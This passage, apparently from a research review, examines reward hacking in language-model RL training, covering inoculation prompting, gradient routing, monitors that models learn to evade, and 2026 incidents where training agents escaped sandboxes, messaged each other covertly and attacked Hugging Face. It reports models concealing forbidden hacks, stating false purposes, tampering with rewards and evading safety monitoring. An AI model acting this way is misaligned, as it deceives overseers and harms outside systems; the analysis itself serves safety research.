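All four models were open about hacking when it was permitted. When it was prohibited, both Qwen models almost always concealed it, Llama often did, and Gemma usually remained open. The larger Qwen model mostly wrote as if it were solving the problem honestly. The smaller one often presented the hack as legitimate, and in 61.2% of its hacks under the harshest warning, it stated a false purpose for the hack.

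After training, the smaller Qwen model still identified these tricks as reward hacks in multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers asked about a solution that the model was itself considering, it was more likely to say that the trick prevented reward hacking.

A prohibition that the grader doesn't enforce may therefore make hacking harder to detect. The reward didn't favour concealment, since the grader checked only the tests and the format of the reasoning. One plausible explanation is that a model is more likely to produce a hack after reasoning that doesn't openly contradict its instructions. If so, RL would reinforce that reasoning along with the hack.

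The experiment does not test inoculation itself. Hu and colleagues do not report how the models trained under each instruction behaved in unrelated settings, so their results cannot show whether permission prevented wider misalignment or the harshest warning caused it.

### How well inoculation holds up

Permitting hacking can encourage it during training. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation can speed up hacking, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that prohibitions delayed it. A model that spends its training hacking also spends less of it learning to do the task.

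The more important test is whether the model still hacks after the developer removes the permission, and the results differ. Hacking almost vanished in *Countdown-Code*, where the permission was only an indirect remark that "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly". Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of puzzle with Qwen3-8B in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Inoculation reduced hacking in their model but did not eliminate it, even with the strongest of several prompts. They had first fine-tuned the model on data that included some hacks, which could account for part of the difference.

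Evidence on wider misconduct is even more limited. Jose and Stastny found a clear benefit from inoculation in Llama, but they note that another replication of Anthropic's experiment found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. Inoculation can hardly show a large benefit in a model whose hacking does not spread to other behaviour.

Another possible explanation for the method's success is that a model learns to misbehave only when its prompt resembles the training prompt, whatever that prompt means. Removing the permission would then hide the behaviour without changing the model's values. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind cues in the context. Unrelated instructions had a weaker effect in the original experiments, which suggests that the prompt's meaning does matter. But Africa and Holmes brought the misbehaviour back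 through a user's prompt, which suggests that part of the misbehaviour remains tied to the prompt's wording.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to the strongest models. The largest model in these open RL tests of inoculation is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For frontier models, the main evidence is Anthropic's report that inoculation worked in its own experiments. A stronger model might understand the permission better and hack only in the cases it covers. It might also recognise more readily when a similar permission applies elsewhere.

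### Changing beliefs instead of prompts

A developer can inoculate only the training it controls. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to give Llama a lasting belief that reward hacking was acceptable. Before RL, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented articles and other documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws.

The model appeared to accept this. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and approved of its own hacks. But once it had learned to hack through RL, it was more misaligned than hacking models that had never read the documents. Its runs had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. Some of this misalignment was present before RL, mainly in the blackmail test, but RL added much more.

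A second set of about 19,000 documents, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, had a different result. Learning to hack had no meaningful effect on how often the original Llama justified its moral judgements by consequences, but it significantly raised the rate in the Llama already trained on these documents. The documents alone did not significantly raise it.

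The researchers conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. Llama had no strong association between hackers and moral theory, but its training data presumably included many texts in which cheating goes with other bad conduct. The invented documents contained about 200 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. A larger or better-designed set might have overridden the old association.

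The failure also suggests that developers may be misled if they test a model by asking what it thinks of reward hacking. In this case, the answer would have been reassuring, but further training had the opposite effect from what that answer would suggest.

### Fixing the grader or isolating the hack

A developer who knows how to build a better grader can avoid both the hacking and its effects on other behaviour. The copy of o3-mini trained with the strict grader rarely hacked and became less likely to bluff about missing tools. In Llama, patching the environment and inoculating the model both kept misalignment low, but only the patch stopped the model from learning to hack, so an inoculated model can still finish training without having learned to write the program the task asks for.

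Partial repairs are less dependable. Developers often use a program or model, called a monitor, to look for known hacks, and subtract reward when it finds one. In a simple example of how this goes wrong, Ward and colleagues rewarded a very small model for correctly answering questions such as what colour a banana is, with a bonus for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". Their monitor recognised every word except "indeed". When they penalised the words it detected, the model learned to say "indeed" every time.

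The same thing happened with Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic puzzles. The monitor could detect only a replaced test. With the penalty, the model stopped replacing tests but deleted a rule of the puzzle in about 26% of its attempts. Anyone relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model had stopped cheating. Zarov and colleagues saw a similar shift when their agents began looking for answers on GitHub.

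Ward and colleagues propose gradient routing, which controls where in the model a hack is learned. Their version works as follows:

1. The developer adds two sets of new parameters to a model whose existing weights stay fixed. One set is for behaviour to keep and the other for behaviour to remove.
2. The model attempts tasks with both sets active and receives the ordinary reward, including for hacks.
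3. If the monitor flags a rollout, the update changes only the removable parameters. Other rollouts update both sets.
4. The model also practises with only the permanent set active, usually in a separate environment that has no exploits.
5. After training, the developer deletes the removable set.

Because the monitor doesn't affect the reward, the model gains nothing by evading it. On the puzzles, the model hacked in up to 38% of attempts during training and almost never after the deletion. On a version of the puzzles that it could not hack, it solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training. When the researchers deleted one set of parameters without having routed the updates, the model still hacked about 22% of the time.

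In this experiment, models trained with inoculation hacked more and solved fewer puzzles than models trained with gradient routing. The two methods performed about equally well in a variant where only half the puzzles allowed hacks. Gradient routing can also fail. If every rollout is a hack, the model never learns the real task, and some useful skills may end up in the parameters that the developer deletes. The researchers chose environments where penalties were known to backfire, and they tested RL only on single-turn tasks, with models of at most 8 billion parameters.

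The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on attempts at command-line tasks, half of which contained hacks, but only a fifth of the hacks were labelled. When explicitly told to hack, the model trained with gradient routing hacked on none of 99 test tasks, while a model trained on data with every hack removed hacked on about 30%. Without that instruction, most methods produced little hacking, and the differences between them were unclear.

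Ward and colleagues measured hacking, not blackmail or deception in other settings, so we can't yet tell from their experiments whether gradient routing prevents emergent misalignment better than inoculation does. It makes sense for a developer to repair known flaws first and use either method for the flaws that remain. Inoculation only requires adding a sentence to the training prompt, whereas gradient routing requires changes to the training system and a monitor that catches at least some of the hacks.

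### The hack or what it means

Whether a hack changes behaviour elsewhere seems to depend on the words around it as well as the hack itself. Llama hacked at almost the same rate with and without permission, but its wider conduct deteriorated only without permission. The effect of the documents about moral reasoning is even harder to explain by the hack alone, because the same training had a side effect only with those documents.

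Hu and colleagues found another sign that a hack's appearance matters, this time without training the models they tested. They gave capable models ten submissions from a smaller agent that had learned to hack, as reference material for new problems. When the hack was a configuration file that made failed tests appear as passes, 84.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's own submissions contained a confirmed hack, compared with 18.6% when it was a command that ended the program early. The figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash were 76.7% and 19.1%, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1% with both. They suggest that the configuration file looks like part of an ordinary test setup, whereas the early exit has no obvious connection to the task. The two hacks came from different source models, so their appearance may not explain the whole gap.

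However, a model's statements about a hack can differ from the associations it has learned. The Llama that praised reward hacking still generalised badly from it. The associations that affect generalisation seem to be more deeply embedded than a model's stated views, and some probably come from pretraining. Differences in pretraining could also help to explain why GPT-OSS and Qwen generalised so differently from the same 371 examples.

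The evidence therefore suggests that changes in behaviour elsewhere depend more on what the hack means to the model than on the hack alone, though most of this evidence comes from one model. Designers may have more influence over that meaning than they expect, because they choose the wording of each task, but they do not control what the model already associates with cheating. One common combination is particularly suspect: a task that says "do not modify the tests" and a grader that cannot detect such changes, which together forbid the hack and reward it. Three of the four models that Hu and colleagues trained this way kept hacking and usually stopped mentioning it.

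## How laboratories changed their training after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models when some of the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to exploit a given software flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

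On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, also during cybersecurity evaluations. It disclosed a fourth case on September 9, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Both companies paused parts of their RL training, and their reasons are evidence of how much developers think environments shape a model's conduct.

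### What the agents were looking for

Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30–40% of its targets. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task. Submitting it would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second model to review their actions and reject any answer they had not obtained as intended. They spent the next few days trying to make a false solution look genuine.

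Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, and secondarily to find answers. OpenAI's simpler account is that the agents cheated by looking for solutions online. The difference matters for training, since an agent that needs only the answer can stop once it has it, whereas these agents kept going because of what they believed about a grader. Højmark and colleagues had measured something similar in o3, which sided more with the grader as its RL run went on. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, so misreading the instructions does not explain their behaviour.

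The investigators could not say how training had produced this behaviour, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained the research model. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the reading. They warn that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

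### What OpenAI found in its training runs

For its technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI examined the training by reviewing the reasoning and actions in millions of past rollouts. It found several habits that RL had rewarded.

One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, although it could test inputs against a hidden copy. It found a flaw that let it access the copy, pasted the program into its submission and earned the reward. Another agent had to publish a post showing a certain time on a simulated social media site that had no setting for the time. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time directly and earned the reward.

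An agent that honestly reported the problem would have failed the social media task, just as it would have failed the accounting task with the missing ledger. OpenAI did not intend to set impossible tasks, but it says unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make them hard to avoid in such large runs.

Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of these runs, agents also probed their surroundings beyond the limits of the task more often as training went on. The review found little change in how often agents sent each other unauthorised messages overall, but a sharp rise in more serious ones, such as those sharing data.

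OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the unauthorised messages began as a generalisation from that training. In May, for example, an agent that needed an unavailable file for its task left a note asking other agents to upload it. If OpenAI is right, this was an implicit incentive, because the company rewarded cooperation through the tool and the models carried the habit over to places where the company did not want it.

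Persistence made these habits more dangerous. The models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. The 198 tasks that no model has ever solved are only 22% of the 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Training that rewards persistence and almost never rewards reporting that a task is impossible would likely produce agents like these.

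CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI called the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. The evidence that training caused it is suggestive, but it comes from OpenAI's review of its own runs, done with the incident in mind. Reinforcement would make probing more common during a run, but so might growing skill, because a more capable model notices more routes to try. OpenAI does not report repeating a run without the faulty tasks, which would help separate these explanations.

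### Anthropic's deliberate test

Anthropic came closer to such an experiment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real RL environments that models had hacked in earlier training runs or that its reviewers had found hackable. The company then placed the model in simulations based partly on that summer's incidents, with another language model imitating every tool's responses.

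The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. It would also tamper with its own reward, satisfy a grader by giving advice on building bioweapons, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's released models.

This result matters because the environments came from a laboratory's own collection. Jose and Stastny had found broader misconduct in a Llama model after RL, but on coding problems that they had made hackable themselves. Anthropic also found broader misconduct, including long sequences of harmful actions, in a much stronger model.

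The experiment also exaggerates the conditions of ordinary training, because every environment was hackable. The post compares the model with its earlier state and with released models, but not with a copy trained on 80 sound environments. Additional RL of any kind could therefore explain part of the change. The simulations may also have seemed unreal to the model.

Anthropic says that defective environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, but it does not blame them alone for its own incidents. It had incorrectly told Claude that there was no internet access, which may have led the model to doubt that the systems it reached were real. The company's preliminary diagnosis is that Claude explained away evidence that the systems were real and was willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

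### What the companies stopped and restarted

Anthropic had intervened in its training twice before July. In February, it discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic changed the environments before resuming training so that the model would not relearn these habits.

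By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix and put them back only after repairs. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

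The pauses that followed the incidents were broader:

| Company | What it paused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, for several weeks | Most RL had resumed by August 31, but some environments still awaited manual review or a better monitor |
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | OpenAI announced the pause on August 18 |
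| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | The run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the two-week pause |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, in September | The date of any restart is unclear |

In a statement quoted by Constellation Research (2026), OpenAI said the first of its pauses was meant to give it time to strengthen its research environments against attack, test them and extend its monitoring. It kept the largest run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluation.

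The Chinese technology site IT之家 wrote in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) that OpenAI announced the September pause amid growing reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI later said that it had paused to work on safety and security, and that this had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Work on safety and security could include fixing both weak sandboxes and badly behaved models.

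By November 18, OpenAI had changed how it trains its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. The company uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the new system, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The post describes training in the present tense, which suggests that at least some training had resumed, but the date and extent of the restart are unclear.

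In its August report, OpenAI also promised to change the rewards themselves by using alignment reward models, which score how safely a model behaves, across its RL training. It also said it would set thresholds for deciding whether to contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next one. The alignment reward models could make up for graders that check only results, but they need the same scrutiny as any other grader, since Anthropic's honesty reward taught a model to add disclaimers.

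### Safety cases for training runs

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of an activity, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it cannot yet match the rigour of those industries.

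A model can be safe at the start of a run and acquire a bad habit halfway through, as the rise in probing at OpenAI illustrates, so a useful safety case would need fresh evidence from later checkpoints. For a run of office tasks, for instance, a developer might have to show that agents cannot reach outside systems, that monitors would catch an attempt, and that cheating has not become more common since the last review.

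IT之家 summarises how approval would work:

- Several senior managers review the safety case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
- The managers responsible for the run answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
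- The developer keeps track of where else it has used a model, such as to generate training data or grade other models, so that it can undo the effects if the model turns out to be misaligned.

The last item addresses a problem from the goblin episode, in which one model's outputs became training data for the next.

These rules would make it harder for one enthusiastic team to continue a training run, but all the reviewers described in this summary work for the developer. OpenAI has since proposed that laboratories share a set of thresholds and prove at each one that their safeguards are adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify the required level.

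### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Monitoring depends heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Both companies try to keep this text from influencing the reward. Anthropic's reason is that training on it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

Suppose that 16 attempts at a task include four hacks that pass the tests. Three of them openly describe the trick in their reasoning, and the fourth calls it a compatibility fix. GRPO would give these advantages:

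| What the grader does | Open hacks | Disguised hack | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the tests | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Also fails any attempt that admits to a hack | −0.26 | +3.87 | −0.26 |

The second grader more than doubles the advantage of the disguised hack and discourages the open ones, even though it looks stricter. After enough training, the model might keep hacking while its reasoning looks clean. The first grader rewards all four hacks, but a monitor can still find three of them, and the developer can then repair the task.

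A monitor that watches actions can also teach a model to evade it. If the monitor stops an agent that tries to leave its sandbox and the attempt scores zero, RL favours the attempts that the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues' model similarly switched to the one word their monitor could not detect. Anthropic says it adapted its new monitor for RL so that the model would have no incentive to evade it, but does not explain how.

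The Hugging Face agents show how developers benefit from not scoring a model's reasoning during training. The agents altered records of their actions to deceive the scorer, yet openly discussed these plans in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned during RL that scorers do not read this reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

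Developers can train on the chain of thought by accident. Before the April freeze, Anthropic found that configuration errors had caused this in a fraction of its runs. Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward may not be enough either, since Hu and colleagues' Qwen models hid forbidden hacks without any reward for doing so. Developers who discard checkpoints whenever a monitor flags a problem also select for models that pass the monitor, though far more weakly than a reward applied to every rollout would.

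### Containment or conduct

Much of the record suggests that developers paused training because they had found their sandboxes too weak, though the pauses could also be evidence that they see environments as a cause of bad conduct. OpenAI's August statement concerned security and monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many of OpenAI's workloads had to wait until the company had moved them to secured environments, a condition that concerns containment rather than what a grader rewards. Anthropic likewise resumed most of its RL after installing a monitor.

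There is also some evidence that the models' conduct depended on the setting. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the model's tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when it had the instructions and software that customers get. The behaviour may have arisen largely because the test was unusual, or the instructions may equally have suppressed a disposition that remained in the weights, as OpenAI's instruction about goblins did.

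Anthropic's earlier interventions are evidence that developers treat environments as a cause of models' dispositions. In February and April, before any of the publicised attacks, it discarded training and withdrew environments because of what they rewarded. OpenAI's plan to add alignment reward models is further evidence. The August and September pauses are weaker evidence and would not establish this on their own.

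In practice, the two aims overlap. If the agent in the social media task had been unable to obtain administrator rights, it would have failed, and RL would not have reinforced its method. Better containment therefore changes what an environment teaches, but teaching the agent to report that the task is impossible would require a different grader.

A few people inside each company make these decisions. On June 27, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to the agents' message board, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own safety leaders, makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August several senior safety staff had recently left, including the head of safety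 systems. Helen Toner, a former board member, welcomed the August pause as a sign that laboratories can take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, but Axios notes that market pressure will affect how long such pauses last.

Outsiders have few ways to check the companies' explanations. Neither company has published a list of the environments it paused. The Decoder (2026) reports that METR has asked for independent researchers to examine whether particular RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The investigation at OpenAI covered neither question. Anthropic's figure of 10% of environments flagged in April is unusually specific, but it combines tasks that rewarded cheating with tasks that were simply broken, and the company gives no breakdown.

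## Pretraining and character training as rival influences

OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their environments had rewarded bad habits. The claim that environments are the main influence on a model's dispositions goes further, because it ranks them above pretraining and character training. In pretraining, the model learns from a vast amount of text about people and AI systems. In character training, a developer uses documents, example conversations or rewards to teach the model a personality or a set of principles. The case for environments starts from the premise that RL now makes up most of the training that matters, which its proponents usually support by citing RL's share of compute.

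### RL's share of compute

According to The Information, xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as for Grok 3. In *Grok 4* (2025), xAI described running RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

A tenfold increase in RL compute does not show how that compute compares with pretraining. If RL for Grok 3 had used 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times that would still be 10%. The phrase "at pretraining scale" suggests that the two stages were comparable for Grok 4, but xAI's announcement gives no totals.

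Cursor built its coding model Composer 1.5 by scaling up RL 20-fold on an existing pretrained model. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor says that post-training (everything after pretraining) used more compute than pretraining had. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85% of the compute to "additional training and RL" but doesn't say how much of that was RL.

Technical reports on open models give much lower shares. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is an older example, and *EngGPT2* (2026) and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) are recent ones from developers with small budgets.

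| Model | What the figure covers | Share of the compute listed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training: 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| EngGPT2 | All post-training: about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours | 1.6% |
| The Indic-first model | RL alone: 763 of about 53,200 GPU-hours | 1.4% |
| Composer 1.5 | All post-training | More than half |

The figure for the Indic-first model is too high as a share of everything that went into it, because its developers list continued pretraining, fine-tuning and RL but omit the original pretraining and discarded runs.

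The premise is therefore true of some models but far from true of others. It may be true of the largest laboratories' current models, which matter most here, but those laboratories rarely publish the numbers. RL's share also won't necessarily keep growing. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a simplified mathematical model of training in which pretraining gets the largest share of an optimally divided budget. In that model, RL's best share first rises and then falls as the budget grows.

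### Why compute is a poor measure of influence

Even an exact share would say little about dispositions, because RL gets very little feedback for its compute. A pass/fail grader gives at most one bit of information per rollout, and less when the result is predictable. If a model passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In the earlier invoice example, where 3 of 16 rollouts passed, this comes to about 0.70 bits per rollout. At a pass rate of 3%, near the bottom of the range laboratories want, it is 0.19 bits. In pretraining, the model predicts every token and can get each one wrong. If a token carries two bits on average, 10,000 tokens of text carry 20,000 bits, nearly 30,000 times more than a rollout of the same length that carries 0.70 bits.

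Much of the compute also goes to producing attempts. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* explains that GRPO needs a lot of inference (running the model without updating it) because the model has to answer each question many times. The usual estimate for training a model with P parameters on T tokens is 6PT operations, and generating the tokens takes about 2PT more. If a developer updates on every attempt, generation is a quarter of the total. If the developer skips groups of attempts at the same question that have identical scores, and these make up 44% of groups, as Bay and Yearick calculated for one set of mathematics problems, generation rises to 37%.

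Post-training's share of compute can also depend on whether it is measured in operations or hours. EngGPT2's developers report that post-training took 1.6% of the GPU-hours, but their totals imply only 0.6% of the operations, because the chips performed fewer operations per hour during post-training. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) recommends that RL papers report total compute and how it was divided among model size, generating attempts, updating the model and scoring. With the same total compute, a larger model gets fewer attempts and updates.

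RL could still have a large influence on values. Most of the information in pretraining concerns facts, grammar and style, whereas choosing among eight equally likely dispositions would take only three bits. Even a weak signal can have a large effect if it is consistent across thousands of tasks. A model's dispositions depend on what its training rewarded or described, and bits and GPU-hours measure only how much training it had.

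### Motives that earn the same reward

A reward depends on what a model does, and several motives can lead to the same action. Suppose a developer trains an agent to match invoices to bank records, with a grader that compares the agent's totals with the correct ones. The agent might want the accounts to be right, want the reward, or want its manager's approval. In this invented example, training cannot tell the three apart, but later situations can:

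| Situation | Wants correct accounts | Wants reward | Wants approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: match a month of invoices | Matches them | Matches them | Matches them |
| In use: it finds an error after the manager has praised its work | Reports the error | Reports it if a grader might check | Keeps quiet if reporting would disappoint the manager |
| In use: it can edit the file that records its score | Leaves the file alone | Edits the file | Edits it only if the manager would be pleased and never find out |

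In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the researcher Alex Turner argued that such ambiguity is normal. If an agent earns reward for reaching a goal that is also the only red object in training, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. On his account, reward strengthens whatever processing leads to it. An agent that earns reward for picking up litter gets better at recognising litter and putting it in a bin. Its decisions didn't depend on the reward signal, so there is no obvious reason why training would make reward its aim.

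Turner concluded that reward would probably not be the primary goal of agents trained this way. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Turner also acknowledged that he had not analysed RL on a pretrained language model. This is a serious gap, because a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating before its first rollout. It may therefore reason about the reward from the start, and RL can reinforce that reasoning.

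Mallen and Shlegeris' behavioral selection model, which the first section introduced, treats training as a competition among such patterns. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of pattern that could do equally well in training. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or wants to keep its influence over the model's behaviour. A schemer wants that influence as a means to some long-term goal. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing users, that happen to fit the training tasks. All three would hack a grader when doing so increases reward. A capable fitness-seeker might later invent new ways to control its rewards, but a kludge would probably not pursue such unfamiliar strategies.

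Earlier training can determine a model's motives if RL rewards those motives equally. Suppose that at the start of RL, a desire to do the task governs 98% of a model's choices and a desire for reward governs 2%. Each round of training multiplies each motive's influence by the average reward it earns. If every grader is sound and the model passes 60% of tasks under either motive, RL preserves the 98-to-2 split that pretraining or character training produced.

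Now let one grader in ten accept a hack. The task motive still passes 60% of the time. The reward motive passes 60% of the sound tasks and all the flawed ones, or 64% overall. It gains about 6.7% on its rival in every round:

| Initial influence of the reward motive | Tasks with a flawed grader | Rounds until it overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | Never |
| 2% | 1 in 10 | About 60 |
| 0.2% | 1 in 10 | About 96 |
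| 2% | 1 in 100 | About 590 |

Reducing the reward motive tenfold before RL delays the change by about 36 rounds, while reducing the flawed graders tenfold delays it by more than 500. The environments have more influence on the model's final disposition in a long enough run, but the starting point matters more when the run is short or the graders are sound.

The calculation leaves out a penalty that many developers apply when the model departs from a reference copy of itself. In the same simplified setting, this penalty keeps the starting odds relevant however long training lasts. The final odds of the reward motive over the task motive equal the starting odds multiplied by exp(d/β), where d is the reward motive's advantage in average reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If d is 0.04 and the task motive starts ahead by 49 to 1, a penalty strength of 0.1 reduces its lead only to about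 33 to 1, whereas a strength of 0.01 puts the reward motive slightly ahead. Real models need not contain separate motives that compete so neatly, but the example shows why people who stress pretraining and people who stress environments could both be right about different training runs.

### What models read about AI

The most direct evidence that pretraining shapes a model's dispositions comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the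 other's.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked which of two things an AI assistant would do in each. In one, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's specification or to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions below but not those in the second.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
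|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 6% in the second set is the most impressive result, because the model could not have reached that rate by remembering matching documents. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, since their effect was six points in one set and zero in the other. A model guessing between the two answers would score 50%, so a rate of 45% or 51% could partly reflect uncertainty about the question.

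The researchers then trained all four models further in the same way, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The models still differed afterwards. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model previously trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model previously trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

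After the further training, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. This complicates the idea that models simply come to behave like the AIs described in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. If so, measurements taken right after pretraining can be misleading about the finished model.

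The experiment also shows that a small amount of data can have a large effect. For one model, the researchers added the good examples only in the last 1% of base training, using about 500 million synthetic tokens. After further training, that model chose the misaligned answer 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as many such tokens throughout pretraining. A developer could therefore train an existing model on this kind of text at modest cost.

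Tice and colleagues did no RL with checkable rewards, which is an important limit when comparing their results with the effects of environments. Their models were too small for long tasks with tools, and choosing an answer about a hypothetical AI is different from passing up a hack that would earn reward. Each condition also had only one training run. In a further test, the good examples did not protect the models from emergent misalignment after training on narrow bad behaviour. This counts against pretraining as a defence against bad environments, since a flawed grader could reward that kind of behaviour.

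### Personas and character documents

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, suggest how early text could have such lasting effects. In their view, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, which it would need to do to continue many kinds of story. Post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data, which is close to what Tice and colleagues tested.

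Anthropic's announcement *The persona selection model* reports that Claude once told Anthropic employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Probably no one designed a task to reward this behaviour. Stories and conversations in which people describe their clothes are a more plausible source.

On this account, environments can still matter, because rewards can affect which of the characters learned in pretraining the model draws on. A model rewarded for cheating might become more like the characters who cheat in its pretraining text, including in their other behavior. That would fit OpenAI's discovery of a "toxic persona" feature in misaligned models, and it would help explain why inoculation prompting works.

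The account may also be incomplete. *The persona selection model* leaves open whether a model could have sources of agency outside the Assistant persona. For example, a long RL run might teach a model strategies for earning reward that don't resemble the behavior of any character in the pretraining text. An explanation based on characters would not account for those strategies.

Developers can also train a model on written descriptions of the character they want, such as a constitution (a document of principles) or articles and stories about how the model behaves. Jose and Stastny's experiments with Llama are a reason to be careful about relying on this, because documents that defended reward hacking changed what the model said about it but did not stop RL on hackable tasks from making the model misaligned.

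Character training can also use rewards, as in Constitutional AI and the conversations that Jagadeesh and colleagues added to an RL run, so it is less of a rival to environments than it first appears. Under the definitions used here, each of those conversations is a task with a grader, so their success is evidence that both character training and environment design matter. It counts against the narrower idea that coding and office tasks alone determine a model's character.

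### How a long run could wear earlier training down

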